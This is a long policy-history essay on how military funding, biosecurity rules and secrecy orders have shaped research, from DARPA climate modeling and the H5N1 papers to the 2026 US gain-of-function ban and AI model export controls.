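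RAND's first experiment removed the ice from the Arctic Ocean in the model. Meteorologists had recently shown that tiny errors in a simulation's starting conditions grow until two nearly identical runs look completely different. The RAND group therefore repeated its runs with small random errors in temperature to check that any change came from the missing ice. Early results suggested that removing the ice did change the average circulation 30 to 60 days later, and that the errors did not hide the change. Rapp cautioned that the group had not yet worked out the effect on climate, and that a model tuned to today's atmosphere might not respond correctly to a very different one.

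Researchers can test a climate model by checking whether it reproduces past climates. Eric Willis, who ran DARPA's nuclear monitoring and had studied under the inventor of radiocarbon dating, insisted that the program needed data on those climates. Perry had about $3 million to spend, and his superiors told him to put $400,000 into studying past climates, a subject he knew nothing about. He telephoned a few researchers he didn't know and told them, "I want to give you a lot of money."

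DARPA had another reason to like climate modeling. It had paid for ILLIAC IV, one of the first supercomputers, and the machine's cost was attracting criticism. Climate modelers needed enormous amounts of computing, so DARPA could cite their work to justify the expense. DARPA's money also rescued RAND's climate modeling, which the NSF had been about to cancel. Advocates of civilian funding should take this case seriously, because the work might have ended without a second funder that had different motives.

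Ruth Reck, an atmospheric scientist at General Motors, told some climate modelers at a conference that modeling was like masturbation: "If you do it too much, you start thinking it's the real thing." She confirmed the remark to Weinberger and explained that scientists were confusing their models with reality. Rapp had raised much the same doubt about his own results. Reck's complaint would have applied equally to a civilian program. She later said that people should do everything they can to slow climate change, even though scientists are far from understanding the climate.

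Nile Blue may have had its most lasting effect on the people it brought together. Before the program, modelers, meteorologists, radiation experts and specialists in past climates had worked largely separately. Warren Wiscombe, an applied mathematician, credits DARPA with turning him into a climate scientist.

DARPA ended the program in 1976. It funds projects for a fixed term, and its leaders had been under pressure to produce things the military could use. In DARPA's interview *Dr. Steven Lukasik* (2007), Lukasik recalled the Pentagon's research chief complaining that the agency had become the Defense Department's own National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF and NOAA took over the climate work, and Perry continued it at the NSF. The researchers were luckier than most who lose a funder, because two civilian agencies were ready to continue the work.

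Nile Blue was arguably one of the first federal programs set up specifically to study how people might change the climate. Weinberger calls it the first US government research on climate change, but if that means research the government paid for, the claim is wrong by more than a decade. The ONR had funded Plass, federal money had supported Keeling's measurements, and Manabe had doubled CO2 in a government laboratory. Nile Blue was also large for its time. All federal spending on climate research came to less than $20 million in 1974, so a $3 million program would have been at least 15 percent of the total.

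Weinberger also gives DARPA much of the credit for the scientific consensus on climate change. That seems too generous, because her account relies heavily on people who ran the program or received its money, and the civilian laboratories had started earlier.

### Secret rainmaking

The suspicion continued after Nile Blue was declassified. In 1973 Caplan still described it as the most important research toward using climate as a weapon. A 1974 Department of Defense study suggests that he was mistaken. It lists a DARPA computer program as the department's only research on climate modification, and concludes that changing the climate would have limited military use because nobody could predict the size of the effect and the enemy would probably notice. The study was secret at the time and written for the National Security Council, so officials had little reason to play down the possibilities.

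But Caplan had good reason to be suspicious, because the military was trying to change the weather. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain and wash out enemy supply routes. When Senator Claiborne Pell asked about it, the Pentagon told him the information was classified. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told the Senate, "We have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam."

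Defense officials finally briefed Pell's subcommittee in a top-secret session on March 20, 1974, and the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations published the record two months later in *Weather Modification* (1974). The record includes charts of the flights, the amount of seeding material used, the total rainfall in June 1971 and the share that the military believed it had caused. It also shows that the operation had covered parts of North Vietnam until November 1968, which contradicts Laird.

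By then the program was over, and it was too late for outside meteorologists to ask for better measurements during the flights. The military had kept its cloud seeding secret from them, although they were the people best able to judge whether it produced rain. Denton writes in *Ecological Militarism* that this secrecy limited attempts to find out whether the seeding had worked.

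## What did biodefense money and security rules do to pathogen research?

After 2001, American scientists who study dangerous germs received a great deal of money and, at almost the same time, became subject to strict security rules. Like climate modelers with military funding, they could still publish most of their work freely, but the rules controlled who could keep, handle and ship the germs. Such controls can restrict a field as much as limits on publication, because testing an anthrax vaccine requires anthrax. The main dispute over publication came ten years later and concerned influenza.

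### The money after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five died. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite an estimate of more than $1 billion in direct economic damage.

The NIH spent around $50 million on biodefense research in 2001 and about $1.5 billion in 2003. Most of the 2003 money went through its infectious disease institute, which Anthony Fauci then led.

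Ebola research shows the effect on one topic. In *Ebola research funding*, Fitchett, Lichtman and colleagues (2016) added up awards from public and charitable funders in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Funding for Ebola and its close relative Marburg rose from $5.2 million in 2002 to $19.4 million in 2003, and reached $45.7 million in 2007, all in 2015 dollars. The NIH supplied 63 percent of the total they counted for 1997 through early 2015.

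Ebola outbreaks seem to have had little influence on this spending. Fitchett and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between the number of cases in earlier outbreaks and the amount of research funding, too weak to distinguish from chance. Until 2013, funders put 74 percent of the money into laboratory and animal studies and none into the larger human trials that show whether a vaccine works. Such trials began only in February 2015, about 14 months into a West African epidemic that killed more than 11,000 people. Spending on product development jumped from about $60,000 a year to $56 million. The earlier money probably helped, since researchers already had vaccine candidates to try, but a funder worried mainly about disease in Africa might have tested them sooner.

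### Who may keep anthrax

The security rules began as a response to a mail order for plague bacteria. Morse (2015), who helped draft the first version of the rules at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the case in *Pathogen Security*. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had trained in microbiology and had ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of the bacteria from a supplier of microbes to laboratories, using a forged letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. The police found the vials unopened in his car. No law prevented him from owning plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged him over the forgery, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

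In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services to list the germs and toxins that most threatened public health, which became known as select agents. Laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received one, so a laboratory that already had anthrax and never sent it anywhere could stay unregistered. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI asked the CDC who held the strain the attacker had used, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete.

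The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 closed this gap. A laboratory now had to register before it could keep or use a listed agent, and government inspectors could visit. The laboratory could give access only to people with a legitimate need, and it had to send the government their names and identifying information such as fingerprints. The Justice Department checked their backgrounds, and the health department decided whether to approve their access. Anyone who possessed a germ or toxin without a peaceful purpose to justify it faced up to ten years in prison.

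The PATRIOT Act barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. These included fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country illegally, people dishonorably discharged from the armed forces, people who had been committed to a mental institution, and anyone indicted for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The law also barred citizens of countries that the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent US residents.

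Laboratories also had to keep inventories. Grant writes in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists had to record exact volumes and report them to the authorities, even when they moved a few drops between containers within the same laboratory. Such records work better for plutonium than for bacteria, because a thief can grow more bacteria from a tiny sample, and the original culture will grow back too.

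The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, sent the letters. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has tested the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with legitimate access to anthrax. The new rules would have made him easier to trace but might not have denied him access.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that the select agent rules were expected to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year, and that the government expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions. Morse reports a little over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012. The difference may partly reflect laboratories that never needed to register and laboratories that gave up their samples.

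Some laboratories did destroy samples. John Galgiani at the University of Arizona was studying why Valley fever, a lung disease that affects about 50,000 people a year, had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. He relied on hospital laboratories for strains from sick patients. The Scientist reports that the laboratories destroyed the strains instead of sending them to him because the rules for handling and shipping them were so burdensome, and his research stopped.

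Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army laboratory, told Grant that getting clearance for its most secure rooms took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer waited six to nine months just to start training in less secure ones. She had also spent nine months trying to get a sample of a virus that had killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. A German institute had examined his body, and by then other countries had also adopted strict rules. Hensley accepted the regulations as a burden that came with the work.

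### The microbiologists' open letter

In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter in *Science* to NIH director Elias Zerhouni. They argued that biodefense was taking money from projects that mattered more to public health. As evidence, they compared the grants the NIH awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those it awarded from 2001 to January 2005.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change |
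|---|---|---|---|
| Germs the government considered likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 | about 15-fold rise |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 27% |
| Harmless microbes used to study basic biology | 490 | 289 | down 41% |

The germs in the first row cause diseases that are rare in the United States, such as anthrax, plague and tularemia. The letter's complaint about basic biology was perhaps more serious, because much of what scientists know about how bacteria grow and resist drugs comes from species that don't make people ill.

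Zerhouni and Fauci replied that the letter rested on a false premise. They said Congress had added the money to the existing budget for biodefense and would not otherwise have given it to the NIH for other microbiology. They also expected biodefense research to help against infectious diseases generally.

The table overstates the losses because the second period is shorter than the first. Per year, grants on harmless microbes fell by about 30 percent, and grants on other disease-causing microbes fell by 11 to 16 percent, depending on whether 2001 means the calendar year or the government's fiscal year. Grants in the first row rose by 464, while grants in the other two rows fell by a combined 371, so displaced work cannot explain all of the growth.

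Some of the displacement may have been only a change in how scientists described their work. A scientist studying how bacterial toxins enter cells could add an anthrax toxin to her proposal and move from the second row to the first without changing much in her laboratory. In the grant counts, she would look the same as a colleague who switched from studying tuberculosis to studying plague.

Zerhouni and Fauci compared microbiology with what it would have been without the new money, while the signatories considered what the same money could have done elsewhere. On the first comparison, the NIH had the better case while its whole budget was growing, until 2003. By 2005 the budget had almost stopped growing and biodefense had a protected share of it, so it was harder to argue that biodefense took nothing from other research.

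### More papers, but fewer per dollar

Five years later, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the effects of the 2001 and 2002 laws. They collected papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after the laws and traced who had written them and with whom. They compared these with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that was not a select agent. If research on all three microbes had changed in the same way, the laws were probably not responsible.

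After the laws passed, the number of papers published each year rose, as did the number of authors and the rate at which new ones arrived. More institutions worked together, and the US Army collaborated more than it had before. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists, which many people had expected the laws to cause, and no domination of the field by a few "gatekeeper" institutions.

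Researchers stopped publishing on anthrax and Ebola at a higher rate than before, but the rate did not rise for Klebsiella. Casman told Grant that the laws had inhibited work between American and foreign scientists, although the detailed results were mixed. Joint papers became more common for Ebola. For anthrax, they became rarer in research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria, although one would expect rules about possession to matter more in research that did. American laboratories may have grown wary of foreign partners in general, or they may have had enough money to manage without them.

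The most striking change was in cost, which the team measured by dividing the number of papers on each microbe by the US research money awarded for it. The first two columns of figures below show the results, as reported in CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center.

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall | Fall relative to Klebsiella |
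|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Klebsiella | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

The team described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research on select agents. But Klebsiella papers also became more expensive, and the security laws did not cover Klebsiella. Something else, such as rising salaries or costlier equipment, must have raised the price there, and it probably raised the price of the other research too. We can remove this general increase by dividing one fall by the other. For anthrax:

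(17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) = 5.67 ÷ 1.53 ≈ 3.7

The same calculation for Ebola gives about 1.5. The published figures are whole numbers, so rounding alone means the true result could be anywhere from about 2.9 to 4.8 for anthrax and 1.3 to 1.8 for Ebola.

Anthrax and Ebola research came under the security rules and also received a large increase in biodefense money, while Klebsiella research had neither. Comparing them corrects for changes that affected all of microbiology, but it can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the money, so we can't attribute even the corrected falls to the rules alone.

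A large increase in grants can reduce the number of papers per dollar even without new rules, because university salaries or military budgets fund some papers that would appear without the grants. Suppose a field receives $1 million a year in grants and publishes 17 papers, three funded by the grants and 14 by other sources. If the grants rise to $10 million and each million still funds three papers, the field publishes 30 + 14 = 44 papers, or 4.4 per million. Papers per dollar have fallen almost fourfold, about as much as the corrected anthrax figure, although no scientist has become less productive. The Carnegie Mellon team acknowledged that it could not match grants to particular papers, so its data cannot rule this out.

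New money also takes years to produce results. A university that wins its first anthrax grant may have to build a secure laboratory and train people before anyone can publish. After 2001 the government wanted vaccines and drugs, and a company that spends $20 million testing a vaccine may publish very little about it, even if the vaccine works.

Still, the scientists described losses of time and money that clearly came from the rules, though they had a grievance. All of those Casman interviewed complained about the paperwork, and some said their work took twice as long. Research money went to guards, cameras and walls. Martin Hugh-Jones, who coordinated a World Health Organization group on anthrax, told Grant it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research."

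The rules probably made the research more expensive, but nobody knows by how much. A better test would follow research on a microbe that received the new money but stayed off the list, or on one that was listed but received little money. Papers per dollar also don't measure whether the rules did any good. Preventing one theft of anthrax could have been worth several times what the rules cost.

### The influenza papers

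The select-agent rules do not stop scientists from publishing their findings. Whether to limit publication became an urgent question in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Both scientists wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, so that health officials could watch for the same changes in nature.

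Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts it had set up to consider dual-use research. The board's definition of the most worrying kind, quoted by Morse, is research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

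In December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before and had no power to enforce it. Its plan also depended on a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and no such way existed. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta that September, much as Hellman had predicted cryptographers would do if the government tried to control their papers.

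In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly influenza scientists and public health officials. The group favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, which many people had not understood. The board had also heard more about how the results could help countries monitor bird flu. Officials had found no practical way to share the missing details with selected people, because of export controls and freedom of information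 law, so the choice was between publishing everything and classifying it.

Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce a vote in favor. His complaint is hard to assess from outside, but the NIH's role made such a complaint likely, because the agency had paid for both experiments and its staff ran the board that judged whether they were too dangerous to publish.

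Fouchier also had to deal with the Dutch government, which told him that sending his revised paper to *Science* would count as exporting sensitive technology and required a license under European rules on dual-use goods. He objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research, and at first said he would send the paper without permission. In April 2012 he applied for a license under protest, and the government granted it within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

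The medical center challenged the license requirement in court as a matter of principle. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the license had been necessary because the exemption did not cover work with this sort of practical aim. An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2015 because the center already had its license and so had nothing to gain from the case. This left unsettled whether a European scientist needs permission to submit a paper like Fouchier's. The US government had funded his experiment, but that did not protect him from Dutch regulators.

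The dispute delayed the two papers by about half a year and changed their content only slightly. By the time the board saw them, the viruses already existed and many scientists knew the results. American officials began to focus on an earlier stage, when researchers apply for government funding.

### From a pause to a ban

The White House took the first large step in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives a germ a new ability. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let at least ten continue.

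In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review. If the NIH thought proposed research would create or enhance a germ capable of causing a pandemic, it sent the proposal to a panel of government experts before funding it. The panel reviewed only a handful of proposals over the next few years. That could mean dangerous experiments were rare, or that the NIH seldom referred them. Outsiders could not tell which, because the panel did not publish its deliberations.

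The government issued a broader policy in May 2024 that covered more pathogens and made researchers and their universities responsible for identifying risky work. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than 14 months and is dated July 20, 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition of this research. Earlier policies had set conditions for such experiments, but this one forbids federal agencies from funding them.

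Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven results:

1. making a germ or toxin more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or better at spreading
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a population more susceptible to it
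7. re-creating one that is extinct or eradicated

It must also be able to seriously harm society, for example by damaging public health, farming or the economy. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

A scientist who applies for federal money must now state in writing whether her project could produce any of these results. If she thinks it might, she and a committee at her university weigh the risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, she and the committee send a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from producing those results to a single government-wide review body. The body should reply within 90 days, or 30 if the research is critical to national security or responds to an emergency. It can also audit up to a quarter of the applications in which the scientist declared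 no risk.

A scientist who unexpectedly gets one of the forbidden results has to stop the work and report the result within 24 hours. If she doesn't recognize that the result is forbidden, she and her university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests, but doesn't require, that journals consider stricter review for risky papers. But a scientist's plan can include limits on what she shares and early notice to a journal's publisher, and once an agency funds the project, she has to follow that plan as a term of the grant. The agency then makes a check on publication part of its funding decision, as the NSF did with Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant in 1980.

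*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a list of germs to a judgment about consequences. A list misses new dangers, but researchers can check whether a germ is on it. Many ordinary experiments involve one of the seven results. For example, microbiologists routinely grow antibiotic-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance works. The ban covers these experiments only if they also meet the second condition, and two careful reviewers could disagree about whether they do.

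Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of high-risk pathogen research, thinks the new US policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology also objected. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful work. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, which partly addresses his concern.

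The suspension under the 2025 order gives some idea of how officials might apply a broad definition. According to Huxiu, it halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can usually treat. It also stopped some research on antibodies. Officials could justify looking closely at a few of the tuberculosis experiments, because a strain that resisted every drug would be a serious danger, but that danger hardly explains stopping them for more than a year.

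NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, kept all the flagged work on hold until the agency had written its own detailed requirements. The policy gives agencies 180 days to do this in one passage and 120 in another, and the shorter deadline would have fallen on November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, 2026, still described the policy as awaiting that guidance. By then, the scientists whose projects had stopped in 2025 were well into a second year without knowing whether they could resume.

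### Research that the government does not fund

A ban on federal funding cannot stop a company from doing the same experiment with its own money. According to a footnote in the U.S. Government policy, stopping all such research would require a new law, which a group of agencies is to consider.

If a university takes any federal money for life sciences, it must check all its research in the field, including projects that a foundation or company pays for, and report the risky ones to its main federal funder every year. The government only encourages institutions without federal money to do the same, and warns that refusing may count against them if they apply later. That warning matters much less to a company that never intends to apply than to a university that depends on the NIH.

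The policy also does not cover most purely computational work. A scientist may use software to design a new form of a virus, and the ban applies only when she proposes to make it. If the research involves a country or institution that the government considers a concern, the ban applies to the design work too.

The select-agent laws have no such gap, because they apply to anyone who possesses the pathogen. A company with anthrax in its freezer must register even if it has never received a government grant. Governments that wanted to restrict risky AI research would face the same choice between grant conditions and laws that apply regardless of funding. Grant conditions would reach academics and nonprofits that take public money but miss self-funded companies, which have the most capable models.

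A new rule on synthetic DNA has the same weakness. From July 2027, scientists with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy, which is meant to keep dangerous sequences from customers who might misuse them. Everyone else can still buy from suppliers that do not follow it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend screening to other buyers with legislative text that already exists.

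## What does secrecy cost, and what does it protect?

Researchers who studied dangerous germs after 2001 got new funding and new security rules at almost the same time, so nobody could measure the effect of the rules alone. The effect of secrecy is easier to measure in the Second World War. The US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, then lifted nearly all of those orders at once when the war ended.

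### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order inventions kept secret. When an application might matter to national defense, examiners sent it to technical staff from four wartime agencies. One agency's recommendation was enough for a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it. The inventor got a standard letter that offered no appeal and warned of prison, a fine and loss of the patent for any disclosure.

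The patent office issued secrecy orders on roughly one in 25 applications during World War II, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. In some wartime years, it made more than half of the applications in radar and cryptography secret. It lifted most of the orders on November 30, 1945. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear inventions.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the agencies' archives to identify 8,475 of the secret applications. Reviewers had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Simply comparing them with all the other applications would therefore misleadingly suggest that secrecy helped an invention.

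Gross instead used the timing of filings, since an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. For each year, he compared secret patents with patents in the same technical class that reviewers had considered for secrecy and cleared. He then looked at how the gap between the two groups changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

| Year of application | Extra wait for a secret patent | Secret patents' chance of ever being cited, relative to cleared ones |
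|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

The positive figure for 1945 is what we would expect if reviewers chose better inventions for secrecy, which then had little time to hold them back. The difference between 1940 and 1945 is 12.9 percentage points, which Gross describes as a nearly 15 percent higher likelihood of citation. The single-year figures are imprecise, and only 1943 and 1945 differ clearly from 1940.

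The citation figures cover only patent holders without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of America's wartime research. Gross found no such effect among the Office's contractors, or in the full sample. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so secrecy probably cut them off from fewer of the people who could build on their work.

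The lost citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. Later inventors cited both groups about equally, so the secret ideas were not permanently forgotten. Gross found a similar pattern when he traced new technical words from patent titles instead of citations. He thinks secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions.

Secrecy also changed which fields firms worked in. For every 10 percent of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field that were made secret, the firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950. The drop was about 4 points for firms without wartime research contracts and 6.7 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Most of the overall effect remained in 1956–1960. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross doubts this explains the result,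 because large firms reacted less even though they find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and customers may have bought substitutes from other suppliers.

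The loss to the country as a whole from the orders is harder to estimate. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the loss was limited, but Gross had no similar fields without secrecy to compare them with.

### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also tested whether the orders worked. He counted how often words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents were used each year in other patents and in books scanned by Google. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents. Then their use jumped and stayed high. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. Words from patents that reviewers had considered and cleared showed no such jump in books.

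This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of public view, though the patent orders were not the only reason. The government also classified its own wartime work, and the end of the war gave people many new reasons to write about radar. A count of printed words also can't show whether spies obtained secret information, as Soviet agents did about the atomic bomb, the most closely guarded project of the war.

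### From patents to papers

A secrecy order on a patent kept the invention from being published, withheld the patent, and often kept the product off the market, so a firm could lose all the income it expected from its research. A scientist whose paper is held back usually loses credit and perhaps a job offer, but rarely a product. Scientists may therefore respond less strongly to limits on publication than the firms' move to other fields suggests.

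The evidence on follow-on work could instead understate the harm from secrecy. Legal scholars have argued that inventors learn little from patents, which lawyers draft to reveal as little as possible. Scientists write papers so that others can use them, so losing access to a paper could do more damage than losing access to a patent. Wartime citations don't settle whether inventors learned from patents, because patent examiners added most of them. They show that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, not that its inventor had read about it.

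The length of the delay also matters for alignment research. In 1940, a wait of two and a half years roughly doubled the time it took to get a patent. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, so after the same wait, a paper about one model's behavior would be mostly of historical interest.

### The Corson report

By the early 1980s, American officials worried that Soviet agents were collecting military technology from university laboratories. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, concluded that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal from American technology and that some of these gains had damaged the United States. But the panel saw no documented case of open scientific communication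 directly causing a critical loss. Spying, illegal trade and ordinary purchases of equipment did more harm.

The panel worried more about know-how, the practical skill of making something work, than about published results. A paper might explain the physics of a computer chip, but a manufacturer also needs the exact steps for making it. People usually acquire know-how by working in a laboratory for months, so a long-term visitor could take away more than someone who only read the laboratory's papers.

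The panel weighed this risk against several harms of secrecy. Researchers who cannot see each other's work repeat mistakes, and outside critics cannot catch them. Good scientists and students may avoid a restricted field, leaving the government with weaker researchers in the areas it considers most important. The panel also credited the free release of information about transistors in the early 1950s with much of America's lead in electronics. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through faster research, to security through secrecy.

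The panel based this claim on experience and judgment, not measurement. Gross found that firms left the fields where the government had imposed the most secrecy, which supports part of the claim.

Some secrets were still worth keeping. The panel wanted strict classification for details such as the properties of a weapon that would help an enemy defend against it. For university research, it recommended no restrictions of any kind unless the technology met all four of these tests:

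1. It is developing quickly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
2. It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Sharing it would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.
4. The United States is its only source, or the other friendly countries that could supply it protect it equally well.

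Much alignment research would pass the first test, but a lot of it would fail the fourth, because researchers in many countries publish similar work.

The panel also described a small gray area of research, including parts of microelectronics, that met all four tests but did not warrant classification. For this research, a funder could bar citizens of certain countries from a project, or ask to see papers when the researcher submitted them to a journal. The funder would then have 60 days to request changes, but the university could still publish. The panel wanted the government to write such terms into the grant or contract from the start, keep a count of them, and not apply export controls to this research.

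### Classified or open

*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a Reagan administration directive known as NSDD-189, covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before funding it and review that decision periodically. If the work is unclassified, the agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

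The directive excluded the Corson panel's gray area. This protects researchers from vague conditions and forces an agency that wants secrecy to use a formal procedure. But classification is poorly suited to a paper with only a few dangerous details. In 2012, under the directive, American officials had to choose between allowing the bird flu papers to be published in full and classifying them.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, examined the directive alongside the administration's accompanying memorandum and found a loophole. The exception for statutes leaves Congress free to restrict unclassified research. Congress did this with the select-agent laws, which controlled who could handle anthrax. COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that NSDD-189 was still in force, but that Congress had moved satellites, including those used only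 for research, from the Commerce Department's export system to the State Department's, which applies stricter rules written for weapons.

A mild condition on publication could also lead to a much harsher restriction. According to Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a project can lose its status as fundamental research if the sponsor limits publication or the participation of foreigners. Suppose a ministry asks only to approve an alignment paper before it appears. If the project no longer counts as fundamental research because of that condition, export rules may apply to it, and the university might need a license before a foreign student can join.

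Agencies have also used labels such as "sensitive but unclassified" to create a middle category of material they wanted to withhold but not classify. In 2010 President Obama's Executive Order 13556 replaced a confusing mix of these labels with a single system for "controlled unclassified information", which a contract can require researchers to protect. The Congressional Research Service (2003) observed that the publications then causing alarm, such as those in biology, were outside the fields that classification and export controls had traditionally covered.

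A middle category may let an agency release most of a study that it would otherwise have classified whole. But a researcher may not know in advance what the label will cover, and a restriction in a contract is harder for outsiders to notice than a formal decision to classify. AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces a memorandum that the Defense Department sent to its own agencies in 2008. The memorandum repeated a rule from 1985, which suggests that some of the department's contracting officers were not following it.

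### Two models withdrawn

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just widely released Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

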